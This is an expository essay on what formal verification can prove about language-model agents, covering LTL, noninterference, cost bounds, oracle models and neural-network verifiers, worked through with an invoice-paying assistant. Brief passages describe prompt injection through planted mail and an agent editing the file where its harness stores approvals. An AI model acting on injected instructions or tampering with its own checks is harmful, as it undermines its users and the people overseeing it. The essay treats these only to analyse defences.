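# Formal methods and learned AI agents: what temporal logic, cost bounds and information-flow checking can and cannot guarantee

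## What do formal methods prove, and what is different about a learned agent?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a computer system may and must do, and for proving that the system complies. A proof covers every possible run of a mathematical model of the system, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Engineers use such proofs on processors, communication protocols and operating systems, where a fault that occurs once in a billion runs can still be expensive.

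Most of this work is older than AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools (functions that read a mailbox, say, or make a bank transfer) and read their results. No programmer wrote down what the agent does next. A neural network computes it from weights, the numerical parameters that training has set. An office assistant will serve as the example from here on. It reads its user's mail and calendar, proposes meeting times to other people, and pays invoices, under three rules:

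- Rule 1: it pays an invoice only after a person has approved that invoice.
- Rule 2: the times it proposes may depend on which slots are free, not on why the others are busy.
- Rule 3: the whole task costs at most five dollars.

We can state all three without knowing how the assistant works inside. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) made this separation a principle for computer security by distinguishing the policy, which sets out the requirement, from the model, which describes the system. Verification then means showing that the model satisfies the policy. This distinction is worth keeping for agents, with the method of proof added as a separate item, because a rule can remain meaningful when the usual way of proving it no longer works.

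### Systems, runs and properties

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced the standard model of a system, now called a transition system. It consists of a set S of states, a transition relation R that links each state to its possible successors, and an initial state s₀. A state consists of everything that matters about the system at one moment. For an ordinary program, that means the values of its variables and its current place in the code. An execution is a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which R links each state to the next. One system usually has many executions because a state may have several successors, for instance when the next input is unknown. The definition doesn't require R to come from source code, and Pnueli noted that the model also fits robots and even biological systems, provided that they change in discrete steps.

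A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run. For agents, a log of events is often more convenient than a list of full states, and *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) suggests treating an agent's run this way. Rules can cover only the events that someone has chosen to log. The paper gives the example of an agent that should answer an email after reading it, where the log records only reading and sending. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then sends the answer complies with the rule, because the log has no event for the leak.

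*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set. An execution that terminates counts as an infinite sequence in which the final state repeats forever.

Suppose a conventional invoice program has three states, *received*, *approved* and *paid*, and two transitions, from *received* to *approved* and from *approved* to *paid*. Every execution that reaches *paid* has passed through *approved*, which is easy to see with only three states. A model checker does the same inspection by computer on models with millions of states or more. It explores every state the model can reach, and either confirms the property or returns an execution that breaks it. If a programmer adds a transition straight from *received* to *paid*, the model checker returns the execution *received, paid*.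 When there are too many states to explore, induction often works instead. Pnueli described it as the accepted method for properties that must hold throughout a run. The proof shows that the property holds in the initial state and that no transition leads from a state where it holds to a state where it fails.

Model checking and induction happen before the system runs. A monitor is a program that reads the trace while the system runs and reports or blocks violations of a rule. It needs no model of the system, but it can check only what has happened so far in the current run.

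### Rules about order

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for rules about the order of events. It extends propositional logic ("and", "or", "not", "implies") with operators that refer to later positions in a sequence.

| Formula | Reading | True at a position when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p holds at the following position |
| G p | always p | p holds here and at every later position |
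| F p | eventually p | p holds here or at some later position |
| p U q | p until q | q holds here or later, and p holds at every position before that |
| p W q | p weak-until q | p U q holds, or p holds forever |

The formula G ¬delete means that the assistant never deletes an email. The formula G(request → F reply) means that every request for a meeting eventually gets a reply. Pnueli had rules like the second in mind. Earlier work on correctness dealt with programs that start, compute a result and stop. He wanted to cover operating systems, for which "halting is rather an abnormal situation" and one must prove that every request gets a response. Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, developed the logic further for programs that run side by side.

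A labelling function determines which of a formula's basic terms, such as *delete* and *request*, are true of a given tool call or piece of text. This is trivial for a call to a tool named "delete", but it is less clear whether a friendly email amounts to a request for a meeting.

The two formulas above differ in how they can fail. If the assistant deletes a mail, it violates the formula at that moment, and nothing later can repair the violation. Alpern and Schneider call this a safety property, meaning that every execution that violates it has a finite beginning α such that αβ also violates it for every continuation β. The rule about replies is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ satisfies it. However long a request has waited, a reply could still come. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because "Every request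 gets a reply within ten steps" is violated once ten steps pass without a reply.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is "until", and it bears directly on Rule 1. The formula p U q combines the safety requirement that p does not lapse before q arrives with the liveness requirement that q does arrive. For invoices only the safety part is wanted, since a person may quite properly refuse to approve one. Hence the weak form. Rule 1 in symbols, for every invoice i:

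¬pay(i) W approve(i)

Under this formula, invoice i cannot be paid before it is approved, and if it is never approved, it is never paid. The formula still allows any number of payments of that invoice after one approval. Limiting each approval to one payment requires a stronger formula, and a proof of the weaker one does not establish that limit.

### Rules about information

Rule 2 is about where information goes. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) introduced the structure that most later work builds on. Every object that stores information has a security class, called a security label here. The relation A → B holds when information labelled A may flow into an object labelled B. An operation ⊕ combines labels, so a result computed from inputs labelled A and B has the label A ⊕ B.

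Denning argued that the labels then have to form a lattice, which is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound (their *join*) and a greatest lower bound. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, banning flow from A to C is pointless, because two permitted copies have the same effect. A result computed from two inputs also needs a label at least as high as both of theirs, or it could leak information about them. The smallest useful lattice has two labels, L for public and H for secret, and allows flow from L to H but not back.

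The same construction handles trust. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each piece of an agent's data a confidentiality label and an integrity label. Integrity runs from trusted (T) up to untrusted (U), and a mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The two lattices combine into a lattice of pairs, with (T, L), trusted and public, at the bottom and (U, H), untrusted and secret, at the top. In the office, a private calendar entry made by the user would be (T, H), and a public web page (U, L). A text based on both gets the join, (U, H), because it may contain secrets and a stranger may have influenced it. Labels can also be finer than two levels, such as a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev another, then only Bob and Carla may read a text derived from both.

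Labels are easy to follow when a program copies data. Denning called this explicit flow and contrasted it with implicit flow, in which information passes through which action the program takes. The 1976 paper gives the example `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b starts at a nonzero value, anyone who reads it afterwards learns whether a was zero, although the program never copied a. This is true even when a is not zero and the assignment does not run, because b is then still nonzero.

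A definition that covers both kinds of flow needs to refer to effects rather than copying. Goguen and Meseguer supplied one under the name noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. To make this exact, take any sequence w of commands from all users, and delete from it every command issued by group G. Write w∖G for what remains. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every w and every user u in G′,

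output(w, u) = output(w∖G, u)

The more common version today speaks of inputs: changing the secret inputs never changes what an outsider observes.

Applied to the assistant's calendar, strict noninterference would be absurd. If nothing secret in the calendar could affect the proposals, the assistant would have to propose the same times whether or not the user was free. So the policy has to list what may come out, a step that security researchers call declassification. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, study a scheduling assistant with just this problem. The user has agreed to share free and busy times, but one of the busy blocks is a confidential interview. Their general formula, specialised to the office assistant, gives Rule 2. For all runs t and t′ of the assistant:

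request(t) = request(t′) ∧ free(t) = free(t′) ⇒ times(t) = times(t′)

Here request(t) stands for the task and any other input that the rule does not protect, free(t) for the set of free slots, and times(t) for the times proposed. If two runs have the same task and the same free slots, they must propose the same times, whatever the reasons behind the busy slots. The wording of the message may vary, because times(t) leaves it out. For Pandey and colleagues, choosing what to leave out is part of the policy and can take considerable human judgment. Unlike Rule 1, the formula compares two runs, so it is a hyperproperty (a property of a set of traces).

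An assistant can break Rule 2 even if its messages contain no text from the calendar. If it keeps the hour after an interview clear but offers the hour after an ordinary meeting, anyone who knows its habits can infer something about the preceding meeting.

### Rules about cost

A resource bound is an upper limit on the steps, time, tokens or money that a run may use. (Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write text, and in which providers bill for them.) If c₁, c₂, … are the charges for successive model calls and tool calls, Rule 3 requires, for every run and every k,

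c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ 5

The five-dollar limit applies to the cost of running the assistant, not the sums on the invoices. Charges are never negative, so once the total passes five dollars it stays above it. The limit is therefore a safety property in the sense of Alpern and Schneider.

The simplest way to bound an agent's cost is to limit the number of rounds. *λ_A* (2026), a formal language for assembling agents, includes a theorem that a loop of at most n rounds costs at most n times the price of the most expensive call. At one cent per model call, 20 rounds would cost at most 20 cents, and five dollars would pay for 500 rounds. These figures assume one charged call per round and a known maximum price per call.

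### The agent loop

The software around the language model is called the harness. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines it as the program that executes the agent's loop, and uses "run" for one execution of the loop from the initial prompt to the final answer. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition in the literature, though most authors say that the model supplies the reasoning and the harness supplies the tools and the constraints.

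The loop itself is short. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the version in Costa and colleagues has the same shape:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's message and the history so far.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces a sequence of tokens.
3. The harness parses this output, which is either a reply to the user or a tool call, meaning the name of a tool together with arguments for it.
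4. If it is a tool call, the harness decides whether to run it, and runs it or not.
5. The harness appends the result to the history and returns to step 1. The loop ends when the model produces a reply without a tool call.

A run of the office assistant might leave this trace: read mail, request approval of invoice 114, receive approval of invoice 114, pay invoice 114, read calendar, propose Tuesday at ten, finish. One can check Rule 1 by looking at the order of events and Rule 3 by adding up the charges.

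A monitor for Rule 1 has to keep its own record of approvals, because the history sent to the model is not a safe substitute for this trace. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and Bolin explains that Codex deals with this limit by replacing a long history with a shorter list of items. The approval of invoice 114 may therefore have dropped out of the prompt by the time the payment comes up.

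Of the five steps, only step 2 is learned. Programmers wrote the code that assembles the prompt, parses the output, checks permissions and executes most tools. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an independent analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which about 1.6% of the codebase was AI decision logic and 98.4% was harness. These percentages are a poor measure of the learned part's influence, because the weights determine which tool call comes next but are not source code.

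An agent is still a transition system, and Costa and colleagues define one in full. The model is a function from a history and a list of tools to either a tool call or a reply. A tool is a function from a store of data and some arguments to an updated store and a result. This fits Pnueli's definition, but one part of R, the step from a history to the next tool call, has no description that a person or a proof tool can readily use. In an ordinary program, that part is a few lines of code, and the classical proof techniques mostly work by analyzing those lines.

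Barke and Murali regard much of the reliability problem as familiar from earlier software, but they identify three assumptions that do not carry over cleanly to agents. One is that the program is fixed before it runs. An agent can revise its plans and memory as it works, and according to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) it can also write new executable interfaces for its task, although the hand-designed harness still controls what code may run. Many agents also get tools from outside servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and Bolin notes that such a server can change its list of tools mid-conversation.

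Another assumption is that basic terms have definite truth values. In a conventional program, an approval flag is either set or not. The assistant may have only an email that reads "looks fine to me". If a second language model decides whether this counts as approval, that model can be wrong.

The remaining assumption is that a run corresponds to one trace. Barke and Murali describe an agent that acquires a resource and hands the work to a sub-agent, under a rule that forbids acquiring a resource twice without a release in between. The same run can be logged with the parent's release either before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes, and it complies with the rule only in the first case.

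A cautious engineer can assume nothing about the learned step. The oracle model does this by treating the language model as a component that may return any output. This caution is reasonable because the assistant reads mail from strangers, who may attempt prompt injection. Costa and colleagues describe these attacks, in which somebody plants instructions in a mail or web page so that the agent carries them out as if they came from its user. Under the oracle assumption, every invoice has a possible transition straight from *received* to *paid*, because some output of the language model requests that payment. This is the same transition that the careless programmer added to the invoice program above. Reading the harness code that builds the prompt cannot rule it out. Only the hand-written code at step 4, which decides whether to run the call, can block it.

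## What do the proof methods read from a program's text?

Most proof methods assume explicitly coded programs, but the languages for stating rules and the models those rules apply to do not. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines a policy as a map from an agent's history of observations and actions to its next action. LTL and the related CTL (computation tree logic, which can also refer to the different ways a run might continue) provide languages for rules about agents. The hard part, according to Foster, is verifying an agent when nobody knows its policy in advance.

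An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of events, whatever produced the sequence, so one could check Rule 1 against a log of the assistant's tool calls or a human clerk's diary. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) defines noninterference purely in terms of behaviour, then gives rules for checking program text as one way to prove the property. As Pnueli noted, transition systems need no source code either.

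Program text matters because it is a short description of a very large transition relation. Even a small program's variables can take more combinations of values than anyone could list, but a proof can treat each of the program's few lines as a single case.

### Three small proofs

Here is a conventional program for paying invoice i. The function `ask(i)` shows the invoice to a person and returns 1 if the person approves it and 0 otherwise.

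```
1  n := 20
2  ok := 0
3  while n > 0 and ok = 0 do
4      ok := ask(i)
5      n := n - 1
6  if ok = 1 then
7      pay(i)
```

A proof of Rule 1, that no payment precedes approval, can start from the control-flow graph, which has a node for each line and an arrow wherever one line can follow another. The only arrow into line 7 comes from line 6, and the program takes it only when ok = 1. This doesn't yet prove the rule, because the graph does not connect ok = 1 with anybody's approval.

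An inductive invariant makes that connection. *Quokka* (2025), which uses language models to propose invariants for ordinary programs, writes a property as a pair ⟨φ, ℓ⟩, where φ is a condition on the state and ℓ is a place in the program, typically the head of a loop. Here ℓ is line 3 and φ is

ok = 1 → a person has approved i

The condition holds when the program first reaches line 3, because line 2 has just set ok to 0. Suppose it holds at the start of some round. Line 4 sets ok to 1 only if the person approves, and line 5 doesn't change ok, so the condition still holds when the program returns to line 3. It therefore holds when the loop ends, and line 7 runs only after an approval. The proof relies on two facts that anyone can confirm by searching the text: only lines 2 and 4 assign to ok, and only line 7 makes a payment.

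Suppose each request for approval costs ten cents and we want a cost bound. The usual tool is a ranking function. Urban's *Termination Analysis* defines this as a function from states to a well-ordered set, such as the natural numbers, whose value falls at every transition. Since no sequence of natural numbers can fall forever, the loop must end. A suitable function has the value 3n + 2 at line 3, 3n + 1 at line 4 and 3n at line 5. The step from line 5 back to line 3 also lowers the value, because n has decreased by one and 3(n − 1) + 2 = 3n − 1.

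Since n starts at 20 and falls by one with each request, there are at most 20 requests, which cost at most two dollars. A ranking function is defined only in terms of states and transitions, but to prove that its value falls, one has to check in the program's text that line 5 is the only line in the loop that assigns to n. The proof also assumes that `ask(i)` always returns.

Compilers can automate some of this work. *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis* (Hoffmann and Jost, 2022) surveys a technique that uses a type system to infer symbolic cost bounds at compile time, again from the program's text.

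Information flow calls for a different example:

`if secret then x := 1`

Let x be public, with the starting value 0. The program contains an implicit flow like the one in Denning's example, and Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, showed how a type checker can catch it. They attach to each programming construct a condition on labels that they describe as purely syntactic. Sabelfeld and Myers give an equivalent system with a program-counter label, pc, which records how secret the information is that decides whether the current line runs. As a procedure, the rules come to this:

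- A constant has the label L (public), and an expression has the join of the labels of its parts.
- An assignment x := e passes if label(e) ⊕ pc ≤ label(x).
- A conditional passes if both of its branches pass after the checker has raised pc to pc ⊕ label(guard), where the guard is the condition after "if".

At the start pc is L. The guard is secret, so inside the branch pc becomes H. The constant 1 has the label L, and L ⊕ H = H. Since x has the label L and H ≤ L is false, the checker rejects the program. Without pc, it would have compared L with L and accepted the program. After the conditional, pc returns to L, because the next line runs regardless of the secret's value.

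This proof relies on the list of variables that the branches assign to. A checker can read that list from the program's text whether or not a particular run enters those branches.

By themselves the rules are only a filter. According to *Giving Semantics to Program-Counter Labels via Secure Effects* (2020), designers commonly build such type systems on intuition and adjust them as needed to prove noninterference. The theorem of Volpano and colleagues supplies the justification. Write M =_L M′ if two memory states agree on every public variable. If a program passes the checker, and runs from M₁ and M₂ end in M₁′ and M₂′, then

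M₁ =_L M₂ ⇒ M₁′ =_L M₂′

*Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (Zhang, 2026) contains a machine-checked proof of this theorem. The theorem does not cover leaks through whether a program terminates, and its converse does not hold. If the line x := 0 follows the conditional above, x always ends at 0 and the program as a whole is harmless, but the checker still rejects it.

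### One line becomes a model call

Suppose a developer replaces line 4 of the invoice program:

`4  ok := model("Has anyone approved this invoice?", mail)`

The harness turns the answer into 1 or 0. The control-flow graph is unchanged, and line 7 still runs only when ok = 1. But the invariant proof fails at the step "line 4 sets ok to 1 only if the person approves". For `ask`, an engineer could have established that step by reading the function's code and finding, for instance, that it returns 1 only after a click on a button. The model has no corresponding code to read. A supplier's email saying "already approved by finance" might be enough to produce a 1. The old argument now proves a different rule, that the assistant pays only after the model has answered yes.

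The cost proof survives the same replacement. It needed line 4 only to leave n alone, which it still does, although the model call must have a maximum price and must eventually return. Now put the model at line 5 instead:

`5  n := model("How many more attempts are worthwhile?")`

If the answer is 20 in every round and nobody approves, the loop never ends. In both cases the developer has changed one of the seven lines. Which properties can still be proved depends on which variables the model can change.

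An information-flow type checker accepts the program `if secret then y := 1` when y is itself secret. If the assignment is replaced by `y := model(p)`, where p is the prompt, the checker can give the model's answer the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. It treats addition in the same way, without using any information about what addition computes. This rule is imprecise. If the reasons for the busy slots are in the assistant's prompt, every proposed time is labelled secret, even if the reasons had no effect on the model's answer.

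The proof stops at `if secret then run(model(p))`, where the harness executes whatever tool call the model produces. To accept the branch, the checker needs a list of everything the branch may change, and the program's text doesn't contain one. If the call sends a public message, the arrival of that message reveals the secret.

### The oracle model

The standard repair is the oracle model, in which the language model may return anything. Let P be the set of possible prompts and O the set of possible outputs. An oracle is any function o from P to O, and harness(o) is the complete agent with that function in the model's place. A proof of property φ then has to establish:

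for every o : P → O, every trace of harness(o) satisfies φ

The trained network, with its random choices fixed, is one of these functions, so such a proof covers it, a later replacement, and a network whose prompt an attacker has filled with instructions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentVerify, which embeds models in finite-state machines as nondeterministic oracles and reasons about them in the temporal logic CTL.

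Quantifying over all functions sounds laborious, but the harness usually distinguishes only a few kinds of output. Consider this fragment:

```
call := model(history)
if call = pay(i) and approved[i] = 0 then refuse
else run(call)
```

If the output is not a payment, it cannot break Rule 1 at this step. If it is a payment, the test blocks it unless the harness has recorded an approval. As before, the proof needs facts about the program's text, in this case that payments happen nowhere else in the harness and that only the code behind the approval button writes to `approved`. An agent with a general command-line tool may be able to edit the file where the harness stores approvals, which would make the second fact false.

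Nobody can prove in this model anything that depends on good output, for example that the assistant understands a request, chooses a convenient time or pays the invoices that people have approved. The liveness rule that every request eventually gets a reply also fails, because one of the oracles returns requests to read the calendar forever. A developer could make that rule hold by having the harness stop after 20 rounds and send a fixed apology. Every request would then get a reply with any oracle, provided that each call returns, but the assistant may still not schedule the meeting.

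Foster anticipates this kind of empty success. Foster defines a safety envelope as a set of safe states that the agent must never leave under any policy it may generate. Proving this directly for an open-ended agent may be intractable, or possible only vacuously, so Foster recommends enforcing the important rules in a small trusted mechanism outside the model. The proof must then cover that mechanism. This seems the right response for rules like Rule 1, but it does not make the agent useful, since a harness that refuses every tool call also satisfies Rule 1.

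The oracle model also discards probabilities. A model that requests an improper payment once in a million runs gets the same verdict as one that does so every time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes this all-or-nothing verdict as a limitation of standard temporal logic, since the safety of a stochastic agent is a matter of probability. A failed oracle proof therefore shows that the harness would not prevent the misbehaviour, but it is not evidence that the agent misbehaves in practice.

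If the oracle "may return anything", a secrecy check can miss leaks. Suppose the assistant can propose Tuesday or Thursday, and its prompt mentions a confidential interview. If the oracle makes a fresh, unconstrained choice at every call, both days are possible with or without the interview, so a test that compares the sets of possible outcomes finds no leak. Yet a real model might choose Tuesday exactly when there is an interview. Sabelfeld and Myers describe this weakness in "possibilistic" definitions of security. A program can satisfy such a definition and still leak once its implementation makes the open choices in a particular way.

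The remedy is to choose the function o first and use the same o in both runs being compared. One of the available functions answers "Tuesday" exactly when the prompt mentions an interview, so the program now fails the check, as it should. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents a formal language for agent programs, uses this approach in its interpreter. The interpreter takes a randomly sampled oracle as a parameter and otherwise runs deterministically. The paper proves that sampling an oracle and then running the program gives the same probabilities as the language's mathematical definition.

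The oracle assumption matters very little when an external verifier can check the model's output. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes this generate-and-check method, which *Quokka* uses: a language model proposes an invariant or a proof step, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. A bad proposal wastes time, but it cannot make a false theorem pass, so the argument for correctness does not depend on the model. *Agentic Interpretation* adds that many questions have no such verifier, for example whether an external parser is safe. Whether "looks fine to me" approves an invoice is another such question.

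### Older cases of missing text

Proof tools dealt with unknown behaviour, most commonly user input, long before language models. For example, a loop might run while x and y are both positive, with the user choosing in each round whether to decrease x by one and increase y by one, or to decrease only y by one. Either choice lowers 2x + y by one, so the loop ends whatever the user does. The same proof works if a language model replaces the user, as long as the harness maps every answer to one of the two moves. Sabelfeld and Myers report a related device from Leino and Joshi, a command called "havoc" that sets a variable to an arbitrary value.

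Library functions whose source code is unavailable usually come with a contract, which a proof about the calling program can assume holds. For a sorting function, the contract might be that it returns the same items in order. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) makes the role of such assumptions explicit by interpreting a language model's conclusion about an incomplete program as a claim about one particular way of completing it. For people who combine third-party components without knowing their internals, Zhang allows one security label per component instead of one per variable. This makes the policy easier to write, but the type checker still has to read the code.

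Some programs acquire new text as they run. A program can call `eval`, which executes a string as code, and a self-modifying program overwrites its own instructions. Both kinds of program are still transition systems if the state includes the current code. A proof must then either cover every string that could arrive or rely on a check just before execution. Foster notes that networked systems took similar precautions. An "active message" could select only a handler that the receiver had already installed, and mobile code either ran in a sandbox or carried a signature.

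Even generating behaviour at run time is not new. Foster's example is Remote Agent, which made plans for a spacecraft about 25 years ago. Its engineers had to supply an explicit model of the possible states and what each action does. A language-model agent has to work out much of this as it goes, including what a tool will do and whether an action can be undone.

Foster sees another difference in how agents treat data. Earlier systems separated the code they executed from the input they processed. An agent interprets a stranger's mail with the same mechanism that it uses for its user's instructions. For proofs, the lack of a dependable contract matters at least as much. The author of a sorting function can prove from its code that it meets its contract, and every caller can then rely on it. A developer can write a contract for line 4, "returns 1 only if a person has approved", but has no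 comparable way to prove it. The havoc treatment is still sound, but it lets the developer prove much less than it did for user input, because the unknown component now chooses most of the actions.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more sweeping objection is that Rice's theorem makes proof impossible here in principle. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

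The same reasoning applies to Rule 1. If we add an unapproved payment after the last line of a program that makes no payments, the new program breaks Rule 1 exactly when the original finishes. A checker that gave the right answer about Rule 1 for every program could therefore be used to decide whether any given program finishes, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do that.

But the theorem rules out only a single algorithm that works for all programs. It does not make any particular program unprovable, and the invoice program above can be proved in a few sentences. Practical tools avoid this limit by giving up completeness, so a termination prover may answer "unknown", and the type checker for secrecy rejects some harmless programs. The type checker decides only whether a program's text obeys the typing rules, which is a syntactic property. A separate theorem establishes that every program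 that obeys them is secure.

Rice's theorem applies as much to hand-written software, which engineers verify regularly, as to learned systems. It doesn't apply to a single model call with limits on the length of prompt and answer, since such a call is a finite computation with finitely many possible prompts. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to verify the network by trying them all. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls whole-system verification before deployment "currently impractical" for pipelines that contain a large language model, which is weaker than calling it impossible. It recommends monitoring at run time as a complement to verification, not a replacement for it.

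The theorem does apply to code that an agent writes, because that code could be any program. One response is to accept only programs designed for proof. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this for an agent that compiles bibliographies whose entries must all come from the computer-science database DBLP. The agent writes programs in Haskell, a language whose types also record what effects a program may have. Only the function that fetches an entry from DBLP can produce a value of type "trusted entry", and the function that adds to the bibliography accepts only values of that type. The type required of the whole program excludes the ordinary command for writing files. A program runs only after it passes the type checker. If it fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

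The principle behind this, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that if the language guarantees a property for all well-typed programs, and all agent-generated code must pass the type checker, the property holds for the entire system. They require the surrounding software to be in the same language, so that no unchecked path remains. Nobody has to predict which program the model will write, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker may reject safe programs. The types ensure that each entry came from DBLP, but the agent can still fill the bibliography with papers on the wrong subject.

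## Can the network's weights be verified as a program?

The previous section treated a model call as a step with no code to read, but a neural network is arguably a program itself, and a simple one. Its weights are a file of numbers. A forward pass turns a prompt into scores for the next token by multiplying and adding these numbers in a fixed order, with a few standard functions applied in between. It contains no loop of unknown length, so it always halts. Anyone who has the weights has a complete description of the computation.

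This is correct, and a research field called neural-network verification starts from it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem for a network f, a set X of inputs and a property ψ of outputs:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

For example, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount at each pixel, while ψ requires the network to classify them all the same way. Researchers call this property local robustness. A verifier usually searches for an x in X that violates ψ. If it shows that there is none, it has proved the property.

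### A network with two neurons

Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The following network adds two ReLUs to an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y ≤ 2.5.

The method that takes the least computation passes intervals through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to help. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both be 2 at once, but the intervals don't record that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₂.

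Linear bounds preserve it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 2)/2. Hence

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which improves the bound from 4 to 3. We still need 2.5, so we split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU's input is negative. Within each case the network is linear.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y equals | y is at most |
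|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| ≥ 0 | < 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| < 0 | ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| < 0 | < 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every case y ≤ 2, which proves the property. If we had asked for y ≤ 1.5, the search would have found the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y = 2.

A constraint solver can do the same job. It receives the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the negated property y > 2.5, and looks for numbers that satisfy all of them. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues say that such methods are complete, because they give precise answers, but scale badly. Using bounds alone scales better but is incomplete, so it may not settle whether the property holds. The leading tools compute bounds first and split cases only where the bounds are too loose. With n ReLUs there may be 2ⁿ cases, but the bounds often show that a neuron's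 input cannot change sign anywhere in X, so that neuron needs no split.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that such proofs were possible for a real application. They applied their constraint solver, Reluplex, to ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as distance and speed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that verification times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

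The tool α,β-CROWN won this competition in 2026 and had also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on five sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Property | Settled |
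|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | limits on the advice for given aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | same class after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | same class after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | the car in the image appears at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
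| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | same class after pixel changes | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, and the image generators have only five inputs. The transformers, which use the same type of architecture as language models, have the lowest success rate even though they are the smallest networks in the table apart from ACAS Xu. Their designers had already simplified them to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced one of the usual operations with an easier one. Both transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

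Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time would also have scored 200. Verifiers do have bugs. Across the regular track, the organisers recorded one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, but the hardware that runs a network rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal having tools produce proofs for their "no counterexample" answers.

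### Why scale is an obstacle

Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the Reluplex paper with proving that robustness verification for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a fast method for all such networks would also solve a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof translates logical formulas into networks. Take the condition "a or b or c", where each variable is 0 or 1. The neuron

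ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

returns 0 if at least one variable is 1, and 1 if all three are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − a. With one such neuron for every condition in the formula, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when the variables satisfy the whole formula. A few more neurons exclude inputs between 0 and 1. To prove that the sum never reaches 0, a verifier therefore has to show that the formula has no solution.

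This describes the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks of this type, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them.

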